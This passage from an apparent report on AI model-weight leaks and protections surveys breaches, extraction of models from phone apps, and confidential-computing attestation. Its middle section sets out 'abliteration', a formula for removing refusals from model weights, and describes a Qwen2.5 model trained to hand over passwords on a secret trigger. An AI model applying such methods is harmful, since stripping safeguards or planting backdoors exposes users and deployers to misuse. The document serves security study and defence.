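The closest case since then is the attack on Fireworks AI, the hosting company through which Cursor used Kimi K2.5. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026 and attributed it to a criminal gang that steals for money. In the second, on 24 October, an intruder got in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that the hackers viewed datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to some customers. Reports differ on when this happened, with UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* placing the unfinished models in the first breach and the Russian business magazine Инк listing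 weights among the data exposed in the second.

None of these reports mentions the weights turning up. A half-trained model adapted to one company's documents is probably of little interest to strangers, and the thieves had more valuable things to use. According to Инк, one attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious software extension. Fireworks was not unusual, since the security firm Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that reported intrusions in October.

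As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed leak of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All the known incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved something else:

- In March 2026 a wrong setting at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about the unreleased Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).
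- In April Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview through one of its vendors. Fortune (2026) quotes David Lindner of the firm Contrast Security, who thought it was bound to happen, since thousands of people probably had access at the 40 companies testing the model. Those outsiders could send it requests, but they did not have the file.
- In September researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, with Claude's help, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

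The lack of a confirmed leak is good evidence that nobody has posted such a model publicly. Users noticed within days that Miqu was unusual, and testers would probably recognise a leaked Claude even faster. But the lack of a confirmed leak is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen a model, since a spy would not post the file and the developer might not report the theft. Suppose each secret theft had a one in five chance of becoming public by now. If three had happened, the chance that none had become public would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

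### Models inside phones and browsers

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, checked how well developers protected the models inside phone apps. They searched for models in popular and recently updated Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores.

| | Apps |
|---|---|
| Examined | 46,753 |
| Contained a model | 1,468 |
| Left the model unencrypted | 602 (41%) |
| Encrypted the model | 866 |
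| Encrypted, and chosen for an extraction attempt | 82 |
| Researchers got the model to run | 29 |
| Researchers extracted the model | 18 |

They identified encrypted files by measuring how random the bytes looked, because encrypted data looks almost perfectly random and ordinary weights do not. Copying an unencrypted model only required unpacking the app. To copy encrypted models, they installed the app on their own phone and watched its memory using Frida, a free tool that inserts code into a running program. Most apps released the memory holding the decrypted model without wiping it, and the researchers copied the model at that moment. One loan app encrypted each model, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory.

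Sun and colleagues report a success rate of 66%, though 18 out of 29 is 62%. Most of the 53 failures before that stage were unrelated to encryption. Some banking apps, for example, wouldn't run the model for anyone without a local bank account. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so a more determined attacker would probably have done better.

Many apps had bought their models from the same few suppliers, so extracting 18 models exposed those in 347 apps that used the same models and protection. With the 602 unprotected apps, that makes 949, or about 65% of all the apps that contained a model.

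The models were tiny, from 160 kilobytes to 20 megabytes, and did jobs such as reading identity cards or checking that a face belonged to a live person. There is little sign that the public swapped them. Businesses had more reason to take them, because one supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared, and suspected that many were illegal. Criminals could also study a stolen face-checking model to find pictures that fool it.

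The researchers contacted 12 vendors, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another was waiting for phones with hardware that could protect its models.

The best-known later case is Google's Gemini Nano, a small language model. By general accounts, Google began shipping it with the Chrome browser in 2024, and Chrome saved the weights as an ordinary file on the user's computer. People soon copied the file to Hugging Face with instructions for running it outside the browser. Google has since published other models of similar size, so people can now lawfully get most of what a copied Nano offers.

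### How copies outlive a takedown

A host that removes a file can try to stop people from uploading it again by checking fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and hobbyists change all of them when they merge two models. The simplest merge takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = (1 − m) × a + m × b

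If a weight is 0.50 in one model and 0.10 in another, a merge that takes 70% of the first and 30% of the second sets it to 0.38. Merging usually works only when both models descend from the same one, as fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion do. After a few merges, it's very hard to tell how much of any original model is left.

NovelAI's leaked weights probably survive inside merged models. An anonymous complaint on Hugging Face alleges that they are in Anything v4.0, a popular image model, and also names the merged model AbyssOrangeMix2. Nobody has proved the complaint, but by general accounts some hobbyists openly listed the leaked model in their merge recipes.

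LLaMA spread partly through models built from it. In 2023, university researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to make a chatbot called Vicuna and published only the difference between the two models' weights. Anyone who had LLaMA could add this difference to its weights to get Vicuna. This respected Meta's licence, since the published file was useless alone, but it worked just as well for people who had the leaked copy of LLaMA.

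People also alter weights to remove safeguards. Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one pattern in the signals passing through the network. To find it, they ran a model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the signals for each group and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction r. Each block of weights W that adds to those signals can then be replaced by

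W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

which stops it from pushing the signals in that direction. The model mostly stops refusing and otherwise works much as before. This is "abliteration", and it needs no further training. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool Heretic automates the process.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with the tag "abliterated" or one of two similar tags. The later count of over 8,000 used a different search, so comparing the two doesn't give a reliable growth rate. CBS News quotes Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, as saying that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

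Hugging Face's policy forbids models meant for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. But *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the same uploader's other models stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader claimed to have tested a version that writes ransomware. These claims come from the uploaders, but Anthropic found in September that the underlying model, GLM-5.3, could write a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

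Removing a model's refusals isn't the same as building it for crime, so the number of these models doesn't by itself show that Hugging Face is ignoring its policy. Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, and security staff do use such models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts the benefits outweigh the risks.

The site has had similar trouble with tools for making fake nude pictures of real people. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that many were still available after earlier investigations had prompted removals, and that most of the uploaders Transformer had previously identified still seemed to have accounts.

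Removing every copy of a model from Hugging Face would still leave other sources. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models over BitTorrent and claims that they "can never be taken down". That claim is advertising, and a file does disappear from BitTorrent if everyone who has it stops sharing it, which is more likely with an obscure model than a famous one.

Downloading copies from strangers is also risky, as it is with pirated programs. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Two contained a password-stealing program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models never reads. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают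 запустить троян* (2026) explains that the attackers had also changed the hidden instructions that come with the model, so that every reply began with a command that installed the program if the user ran it. Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

Five in 3.27 million is too few to deter many people, but the scan looked only at the files and their instructions. An attacker can also hide bad behaviour in the weights themselves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to hand over a project's passwords when given a secret trigger. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a digital signature that shows the file is the one the developer published. That advice gives cautious companies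 a reason to avoid leaked or altered weights, since the developer won't have signed an altered copy and is unlikely to vouch for a leaked one.

### Did weights spread like films?

Biddle and colleagues assumed that some users would always have a copyable version, that people would copy whatever interested them and that fast connections would link them. All three assumptions held for these leaks. None of the leaks began with someone breaking copy protection. NovelAI's files came from its own systems, and Meta and Mistral had each given unencrypted weights to outsiders, one of whom passed them on. Most of the early film copies that Byers and colleagues traced had also leaked through people who had a copy before the public did.

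The Miqu leak is most relevant to developers that plan to license weights to a few customers, because Mistral had shared the model with only a few and it still leaked. It doesn't show how likely such a leak is, because firms that kept their copies safe would not have made the news, and an old model may have seemed less worth guarding.

The second assumption helps explain why some weights spread and others didn't. People wanted a language model close to GPT-4 and an image model that drew like a paid service. Few wanted a face-checking model from a banking app, although it was easier to get. Running costs did little to limit the spread, since all three leaked models were small enough for well-equipped hobbyists to run, at least after compression.

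In one respect, weights were harder to suppress than pirated films. Film pirates needed their own sites for storage and search, and film owners could sue those sites or have them blocked. Merged and altered models are hosted on Hugging Face alongside millions of lawful ones, and few model owners would ask a court to close a site where they publish their own work. However, Hugging Face acts on takedown notices, which The Pirate Bay never did.

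The owners fared reasonably well. In an internal document that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that Meta was the clear winner from the LLaMA leak, because outsiders were now improving its model for free. This resembles the network effect that Conner and Rumelt described for pirated software. Meta published Llama 2 that July with a licence that allowed most commercial use, though it is unclear how far the leak influenced the decision. Meta could afford to give the model away because it earned its money from advertising. A developer that earns its money by selling access to its model gains much less from free copies.

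Mistral also kept growing, and losing an old model did not damage its business much. Investors reportedly valued the company at about €6 billion within five months of the leak. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) shows it leaning further towards publishing its models a year later.

NovelAI is the best test of the three, because the leaked files were the product it was selling at the time, and subscribers with a good gaming PC could have stopped paying. It has not published subscriber numbers, so outsiders don't know how many did. But it stayed in business, and by most accounts it released a much better image model about a year later. People with the leaked copy had to subscribe to use the new model.

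## How would trusted hardware let an owner place weights on someone else's machine?

An early customer of Mistral received a file that its staff could copy, and an employee leaked it. A developer that wants to run its model inside a bank or a ministry needs a way to put the weights on the customer's machine without letting the customer copy them. When Sun and colleagues contacted phone app makers, one was already waiting for hardware that could do this. Server chips with this ability are now on sale.

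A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Confidential computing means using TEEs in servers, including servers with AI chips. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) compare a TEE to a black box, which hides the program and its data and shows the user only selected results. Barak and colleagues proved that no software tool can turn every program into such a black box. Their proof doesn't apply to TEEs, which rely on a chip and are therefore only as secure as that chip.

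### One encrypted file, step by step

Suppose a developer sells a bank the use of a model the size of Mistral Large 4, which has 1,050 gigabytes of weights. The bank owns a server with Intel processors and eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, like the one tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the eight can hold the weights and have about 400 gigabytes left for conversations.

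Nvidia publishes few details of its side of the process, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025) worked out much of it by watching an older Nvidia chip, the H100, start up. The description of the later steps, in which the developer releases its key, is based on *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026).

1. **The chip gets an identity.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into each AI chip. The chip can use this key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. Intel vouches for its processors in a similar way.
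2. **The file arrives.** The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the bank, which can copy the encrypted file but can't use it.
3. **The software starts.** The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server never has. It also records a fingerprint of the software it loads. Inside the AI chip, each piece of built-in software checks Nvidia's signature on the next before running it.
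4. **The processor and AI chips agree on keys.** The protected machine and each AI chip set up a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. On an H100 there are 44.
5. **The chips report.** The processor and AI chips sign statements of what they are and what software they are running. This is remote attestation. Each request to an AI chip contains a new random number that the chip must include in its report, so nobody can reuse an old one.
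6. **The developer checks.** Its key server confirms that the signatures lead back to Intel and Nvidia, that neither company has withdrawn the certificates, and that the fingerprints match approved versions. An H100's report has room for 64 fingerprints.
7. **The developer releases the key.** If everything matches, the key server sends the key for the weights to the protected machine.
8. **The model runs.** The protected machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the keys from step 4 and passes them to the AI chips. The chips decrypt them and start answering the bank's requests.

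The AI chip signs its report with a key made by combining its secret with the fingerprints of its own software, rather than directly with the key from step 1. Altered software would produce a different key, and the developer would see that the certificate didn't match.

Step 8 takes longer than on an ordinary server. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second into each protected chip in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. If the eight chips load in parallel, each needs about 131 gigabytes, which takes 13 to 38 seconds. The weights load only when the model starts, because they stay in the AI chips' memory afterward.

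Attestation shows the developer which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers. A Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a running program's environment, even in a confidential virtual machine. The administrator could then read the data inside, although every chip's attestation was accurate. The researchers' system fingerprints the AI program itself, gives the key only to that program, and disables the operating system's tools for copying memory.

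A developer placing weights at the bank would therefore have to supply the software for the protected machine, or at least check it line by line, and ensure that the bank could not log in. The developer would also have to approve new fingerprints with every update.

### Where the weights are readable

The weights pass through several parts of the server, and the protection differs from one to another.

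| Place | What protects the weights |
|---|---|
| The bank's disk | The developer's encryption |
| The processor's memory | Encryption with a key inside the processor |
| The link between processor and AI chip | Encryption with the keys from step 4 |
| Links between AI chips in the same server | Encryption on Blackwell chips, such as the B200 |
| The AI chip's own memory | No encryption, but the chip refuses outside requests to read it |
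| The calculating circuits | No encryption, only the difficulty of getting inside the chip |
| The network to another server | Nothing from the chips, so software must encrypt the traffic |

Gu and colleagues, who examined the security design, say the weights must be unencrypted in the AI chip's memory for the chip to use them. Jain and colleagues agree, explaining that the chip reads its weights over and over for every token, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there as well as elsewhere, but their account is less reliable on this point because they measured speed and took the protection as given.

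Gu and colleagues tested how well an H100 blocks outside requests by trying to read all 4.2 million addresses through which the host, the unprotected part of the server, normally controls the chip. About 8% returned a nonzero value with protection off, but only 1,042 addresses did with protection on. Nobody outside Nvidia seems to know what all of those are for.

The host can also see when commands are sent to the chip and some details of how they are queued, although the commands themselves are encrypted. Gu and colleagues reported this to Nvidia and recommended encrypting those details too. They didn't show that anyone could recover weights from this information.

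### What changes from ordinary DRM

Like the buyer of a DVD, the bank still has the locked file, the key and the machine that unlocks it. The trusted client problem remains, but the bank has fewer ways to exploit it. A TEE should stop the bank from pausing the program, reading its memory or replacing the software it runs on, and make it much harder to get at the weights by opening the case.

The hypervisor that bypassed Denuvo falsely reported to the game that it was running on an approved PC. A hypervisor under a confidential virtual machine can't fake the chip's report because it doesn't have the signing key. An attacker can't delete the check either, because it runs on the developer's key server, and a program with the check removed would have a different fingerprint and get no key from the server.

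The developer also has more control than a film studio did. DVD players left the factory with their keys inside, but the bank's server must get the key from the developer again each time the protected machine starts. The developer can refuse if the bank has stopped paying or a chip has a known flaw. It can also build rules into the approved software, such as a daily usage limit or classifiers that block dangerous requests.

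The nearest precedent is the pay-television smartcard, which also kept its keys in a chip the customer owned. Each AI chip has its own key, but every customer has the same weights, so the developer loses exclusivity if one customer extracts them from one server.

### What the protection costs

If protection requires a developer or customer to buy many more chips, they may decide to go without it. Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same server, changing only whether the protection was on. The table also includes a result from Schambach and colleagues, who used a slightly older Nvidia chip, the H200. "Patched" means the researchers used software modified for confidential computing.

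| Model | Chips | Conditions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 B200 | Patched, long replies | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Patched, long replies | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Patched, short replies | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | Patched | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | Standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 H200 | Nvidia's software, short requests and replies | 35% to 63% |
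| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 8 B200 | Standard precision | 13% |

Most of the cost on a single chip comes from sending it commands. An unprotected B200 takes 3.45 microseconds to accept a command from the processor, while a protected one takes 15.7, because the processor and chip have to encrypt and check it. The extra time is

extra time per step = commands per step × about 12 microseconds

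In one test, Qwen3.5-9B answered eight requests at once, so each step produced eight tokens. The software sent about 185 commands per step, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. The measured speed fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179, as the formula predicts. Software that bundles many commands into one avoids most of this slowdown. Large models lose a smaller share of their speed because each step takes longer.

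With standard software, Qwen3-8B had a different problem. The chip had to wait after each step while the new tokens travelled back to the processor through the encrypted link. A patch that copies the tokens in the background removes nearly all of this delay.

When a model runs on several chips, they also have to encrypt the data they send each other, which slows those links by 10% to 18%. The chips exchange the most data while processing the user's request, so encryption slows short replies proportionally more than long ones. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its speed with 256-token replies and about 3% with 2,048-token replies.

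A customer spending $30,000 a month on chips would pay about $930 more for the same output with a 3% slowdown, and about $16,000 more with a 35% slowdown. The smallest slowdowns are realistic only for operators who use the patches, and Asad and Grunseid say the main patch was not yet standard in popular programs for running models. Both work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, probably benefits from reports of small slowdowns, though they published the unfavourable results too.

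They didn't measure how long attestation or start-up took, and they ran every test on one server. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs at least 16 B200s at one byte per parameter, so it would have to run on two of these servers. Data moving between AI chips in different servers would have to pass through both servers' processors, because confidential computing blocks the faster direct route. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, avoids this for most purposes. According to Jain and colleagues, its protection covers a whole rack of 72 chips.

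### Gemini in the customer's building

Google is the clearest case of a leading developer putting a closed model on customers' premises. Google Distributed Cloud installs and manages Google's software in the customer's data centre. In 2025, Hecht announced in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* that Gemini would soon run there on Nvidia's Blackwell chips with confidential computing. Google Cloud said Dell would supply the servers.

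The rollout was slower than some announcements suggested. Nvidia later said customers could deploy Gemini this way, but in April 2026 IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) still described it as a preview. In July, The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reported that Indian companies and public bodies would be able to run Gemini entirely within their own infrastructure, with the supporting services cut off from the public internet. In November, Fraga's *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros* (2026) reported that Google was also bringing Gemini to Cloud Dedicated, which it offers to European customers who want their cloud services under European control.

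Google and Nvidia mainly advertise that the hardware protects customers' data. A hospital or bank can use Gemini without sending records to Google, and even the people who run the servers can't see its prompts. The Paypers' *nvidia teams up with google cloud to bring ai reasoning to businesses* says that the same hardware also lets model owners, such as Google, guard against unauthorised access or tampering. Google gives these sites Gemini as a locked file, much as DVDs and phone apps are distributed.

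A site with no internet connection can't get a key from the developer each time the server restarts. A key server on the site would have to check the reports and hold the keys instead, and it would need its own TEE to keep the customer from taking the keys. Schambach and colleagues run their key server inside a TEE for this reason. A disconnected site also can't find out at once that Nvidia has withdrawn a chip's certificate, so the developer would be less able to react to a newly discovered flaw.

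Google can limit its losses by placing models with customers a few months after release, when free ones have nearly caught up.

Apple uses confidential computing to protect its users on another company's machines. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple is moving some of the AI processing for its devices to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia chips. Apple keeps a permanent record of the servers it uses there, and its devices send data only to software that Apple has approved. For the most sensitive parts of the software, Apple requires attestation backed by at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who could forge one vendor's signature would still need to forge another's.

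Apple says the purpose is to keep users' data private, but a system that hides data from Google's staff should also hide Apple's weights from them. Other developers can get similar protection in Google's public cloud. In April 2026, Nvidia announced a preview of confidential machines with Blackwell chips in that cloud, and listed AI models among the things the machines protect.

### Licences for one device

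In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose giving customers the weights of commercial models to run on their own laptops and office servers. The customer's device would first prove its identity to the developer's licensing server, which would encrypt the key for the weights so that only that device's security chip could recover it. Someone who copied the encrypted weights and the licence to another computer could not decrypt the weights. The device would load the weights into memory without saving a readable copy to disk.

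Vinjam and Narukulla also suggest sending updates as a list of the weights that changed. They estimate that a minor update changes 2% to 5% of the weights, so sending only those would cut the download by 95% to 98%. They have designed the system but not tested it, and Vinjam has applied for patents on several parts of the wider design.

The scheme is weakest after the device recovers the key. The devices include small office servers with gaming graphics cards and a TPM, a chip found in most modern PCs that stores keys and signs reports. A TPM doesn't encrypt the computer's memory, so a customer with administrator rights could copy the decrypted weights from there, as Sun and colleagues did with models in phone apps. The licence would stop people from casually sharing the file, but it would protect the weights from a skilled customer only on hardware that also protects them while the model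 runs.

### Shielding part of the model

Phones and laptops often have a TEE that is too small or slow for a whole model and doesn't cover the chip that does most of the calculating. Researchers have suggested putting a small but essential part of the model in the TEE and leaving the rest unprotected. The expensive dongles Anderson describes worked the same way, doing part of the program's work themselves.

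A layer of a neural network mostly multiplies its input x by a large block of weights W. The owner can split W into two parts, so that

Wx = Ax + Bx

The fast chip computes Ax without protection, and the TEE computes Bx. The owner can choose B so that A is useless alone, and can build B from two thin blocks of weights so that it takes little memory and computation. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, W has 16 million weights. If each thin block is 4,000 by 10, the TEE needs only 80,000 weights, or 0.5% as many.

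A customer who sees what enters and leaves the TEE can defeat this simple version. Each pair of x and Bx gives 4,000 equations about B, and 4,000 sufficiently different inputs are enough to calculate it exactly. Each token supplies one input, so about ten pages of text could be enough. A safer design also has to disguise this traffic, which adds computation at every layer. The customer may not need B exactly. Brown and colleagues describe a thief who repairs compressed weights with extra training, and a customer might fill in the missing part the same way, especially if the owner built the model from an open-weight one.

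### Scrambled memory

Jain and colleagues' system, CloakLM, needs no special hardware. Programs that run models usually place the weights in the AI chip's memory in long, orderly stretches, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong to which layer. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in two-megabyte pieces. It can also fill the link to the chip with dummy traffic, which slows anyone copying memory through that link.

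The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Their attack rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from copied memory in about eight hours, but couldn't rebuild 64 megabytes in that time when CloakLM was running. CloakLM's dummy traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, but replies were no slower.

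Jain and colleagues tested their defence with an attack that tried different orders for the pieces until the model gave the right answer. This was bound to fail, because 64 megabytes make 32 pieces, which can go in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. An attacker who learned to recognise which pieces fit together might do much better. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may find a way round the defence, which aims only to make copying more expensive.

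CloakLM also assumes that the developer controls the server's operating system, which holds the map of where each piece went. It therefore suits a developer who rents machines and worries about other customers or a device attached to the hardware. It would not protect weights from a bank that ran the server, because the bank could read the map. A TEE could hide the map from the bank, and the scrambling might then partly protect the weights in the AI chip's memory, which the TEE doesn't encrypt.

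### Whom the hardware is meant to keep out

The table shows what confidential computing on Nvidia chips is designed to do. The actual protection can be weaker, because researchers have found flaws in the Intel and AMD technology it depends on.

| Opponent | Is the design meant to stop them? |
|---|---|
| A remote intruder who takes over the server's main operating system | Yes |
| Another customer on the same server | Yes |
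| Cloud staff with administrator rights | Yes, if they can't log in to the protected machine |
| Somebody who taps the links between chips or installs altered chip software | Yes |
| A remote intruder who breaks into the program running the model | No |
| The machine's owner, using a laboratory to open the AI chip and read its memory | No |
| A customer who saves the model's replies to train another model | No |

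The program that runs the model needs the weights in readable form, so an intruder who used a flaw to take control of it could read them too. The chips would not prevent this, because the intruder would be using software that the developer had approved. The developer still has to keep that program small and well tested, and to limit how much data can leave the protected machine.

Distillation may be easier for a customer with its own copy of the model. If the hardware hides every prompt from outsiders and the site has no internet connection, the developer can't notice the millions of requests that distillation takes. A usage limit inside the approved software could slow distillation, but it would also restrict honest customers who bought their own servers to use the model heavily.

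Nvidia's design is meant to withstand a machine owner who controls the operating system, attaches devices to the links or removes the AI chips. It doesn't cover someone who opens a chip's package to reach the memory inside. Gu and colleagues say that this is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That would deter most banks, but a government could afford to ruin chips while learning how to do it. At $30,000 each, a hundred ruined chips would cost $3 million, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model.

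## How has trusted hardware held up when the attacker owns the machine?

Since at least the pay-television smartcards of the 1990s, companies have sold customers chips meant to keep secrets from them. Most of the people who have broken trusted hardware were hobbyists, academics and small pirate firms with far less money than a government, usually working on a machine they had bought in a shop. How long those chips went unbroken is the best available guide to how long model weights might stay secret in a bank's server room.

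### Cards and consoles

Pirates cloned each new pay-television card within months. According to *Copyright and DRM*, a British pirate, Chris Cary, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to work out the design of Sky's card. He sold forgeries through a front company in Ireland, where they were not yet illegal. Sky put a spy in his Dublin sales office, and she photocopied documents showing that he was really running the business from Britain. The British authorities didn't want to prosecute, so Sky brought a private prosecution and won. When Cary absconded from an open prison, Sky's detectives tracked him to New Zealand. Cary was easier to find because he needed customers to earn back his $105,000, whereas a company that extracted a rival's weights for its own use would not have to advertise.

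Console makers have even more reason to invest in a good lock, because they often sell the machine for less than it costs to make and earn the money back on games. A console therefore runs only software that carries the maker's digital signature.

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, and its security held for about four years. Until 2010 Sony let owners install Linux on it, and a common explanation is that this left skilled hobbyists with little reason to attack it. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed at a hackers' conference in Berlin how to recover Sony's secret signing key. According to Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* (2010), Sony's signature method needs a new random number for each signature, but Sony kept using the same one. Each signature is like an equation with two unknowns, the secret key and the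 random number. Two signatures with the same random number give two equations with the same two unknowns, so anyone can solve for both.

Sony had never put the master key in a console, so stronger protection inside the machine would not have helped. BBC's *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key* reports that an American hacker used a similar method to extract the key and published it. A member of fail0verflow said there was "no recovery from this". That was a little overstated, because by general accounts Sony changed the keys for later games, but consoles whose owners refused the update stayed open.

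Microsoft's Xbox One lasted much longer. It went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware until March 2026. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about the console's security, Microsoft's Chen (2019) claimed that hackers had modified every earlier console for piracy, while the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had survived for nearly six years. He was right about the Xbox One, but by general accounts the PlayStation 4 could run pirated games by early 2018.

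According to notes on another of Chen's talks in 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Microsoft assumed that the owner would put probes on every pin of the processor and tamper with anything the chip read from the disk or memory. Microsoft trusted only the inside of the processor, where the parts are too small to alter cheaply. Each key was available only during the stage of start-up that needed it. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600.

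Microsoft also planned for some of its defences to fail. It tied each version of the system software to changing keys so that breaking one version would not open the next, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of the talk presenting the hack that finally broke the console. This worked in 2024, when two researchers released an attack on the part of the system that runs apps. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) records that Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app the attack relied on. According to Wccftech's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, one of the developers said the attack was not a jailbreak, and it did not allow piracy.

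The exception was the first code that runs when the console starts, about 19 kilobytes that Microsoft had burned into the chip and could not update. The researcher Markus Gaasedelen got past it by disturbing the chip's power supply at two precise moments. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says that each disturbance worked about 1% of the time, so both worked together about once in 10,000 tries, and that finding the right settings first took millions of tries. Somebody who owns the machine can keep trying, and at one restart a second, 10,000 tries take less than three hours.

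The Xbox One hack lets attackers decrypt the console's games and system software, and Microsoft cannot patch it, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) notes that the hack affects only the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

### Restrictions on ordinary PCs

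Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K successor to Blu-ray, relied on a trusted execution environment in the customer's own PC. Its newer version of AACS required Intel's SGX, which sets aside a protected area of memory for part of a program. PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play these discs on a PC, kept its keys there.

Researchers kept finding flaws in SGX, and Intel kept issuing repairs, but customers got the repairs through updates from their motherboard makers. These updates appeared between 37 and 329 days after a major flaw became public, and customers then had to install them. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that PowerDVD accepted machines without the latest repairs because it was impractical to make people update their motherboards to watch a film. The researchers ran PowerDVD on an outdated machine and extracted the keys that sign the machine's attestation reports.

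Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess* describes a 2023 talk that included the first demonstration of an Ultra HD disc playing on an unofficial platform. Decrypted copies of some films were reportedly already circulating in 2017, about a year after the format went on sale, though it is unclear how the people who made them got the keys.

Intel then removed SGX from its newer PC processors. Slashdot's *Intel's Dropping of SGX Prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray Playback on PCs* reports that owners of those PCs could no longer play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Pirated copies still played because they didn't need SGX.

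Nvidia built a limit on cryptocurrency mining into the same family of chips that people use for AI. The limit was an attempt to control what customers could do with hardware they owned, though it hid no file. By general accounts, the RTX 3060, a gaming card released in February 2021, roughly halved its speed when it detected the calculations for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners had been buying up cards that gamers wanted. Nvidia said that the chip, its built-in firmware and the driver on the PC all checked one another, so changing the driver alone would not remove the limit.

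About three weeks later, Nvidia published a test version of the driver that left the limit out by mistake. Starting in May 2021, it put a revised limiter on its cards. Mining programs recovered much of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022. Miners earned money every day from each card, so they had a strong reason to keep trying until Ethereum ended mining that September.

### Why the Xbox One lasted longest

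The table compares these cases. A dagger (†) again marks dates and durations from general accounts.

| Hardware | On sale from | First public break | Time it held | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-TV smartcards | 1990s, replaced regularly | Within months of each new card | Months | Pirates took the chip apart |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006† | December 2010 | About 4 years† | Sony misused its signing key |
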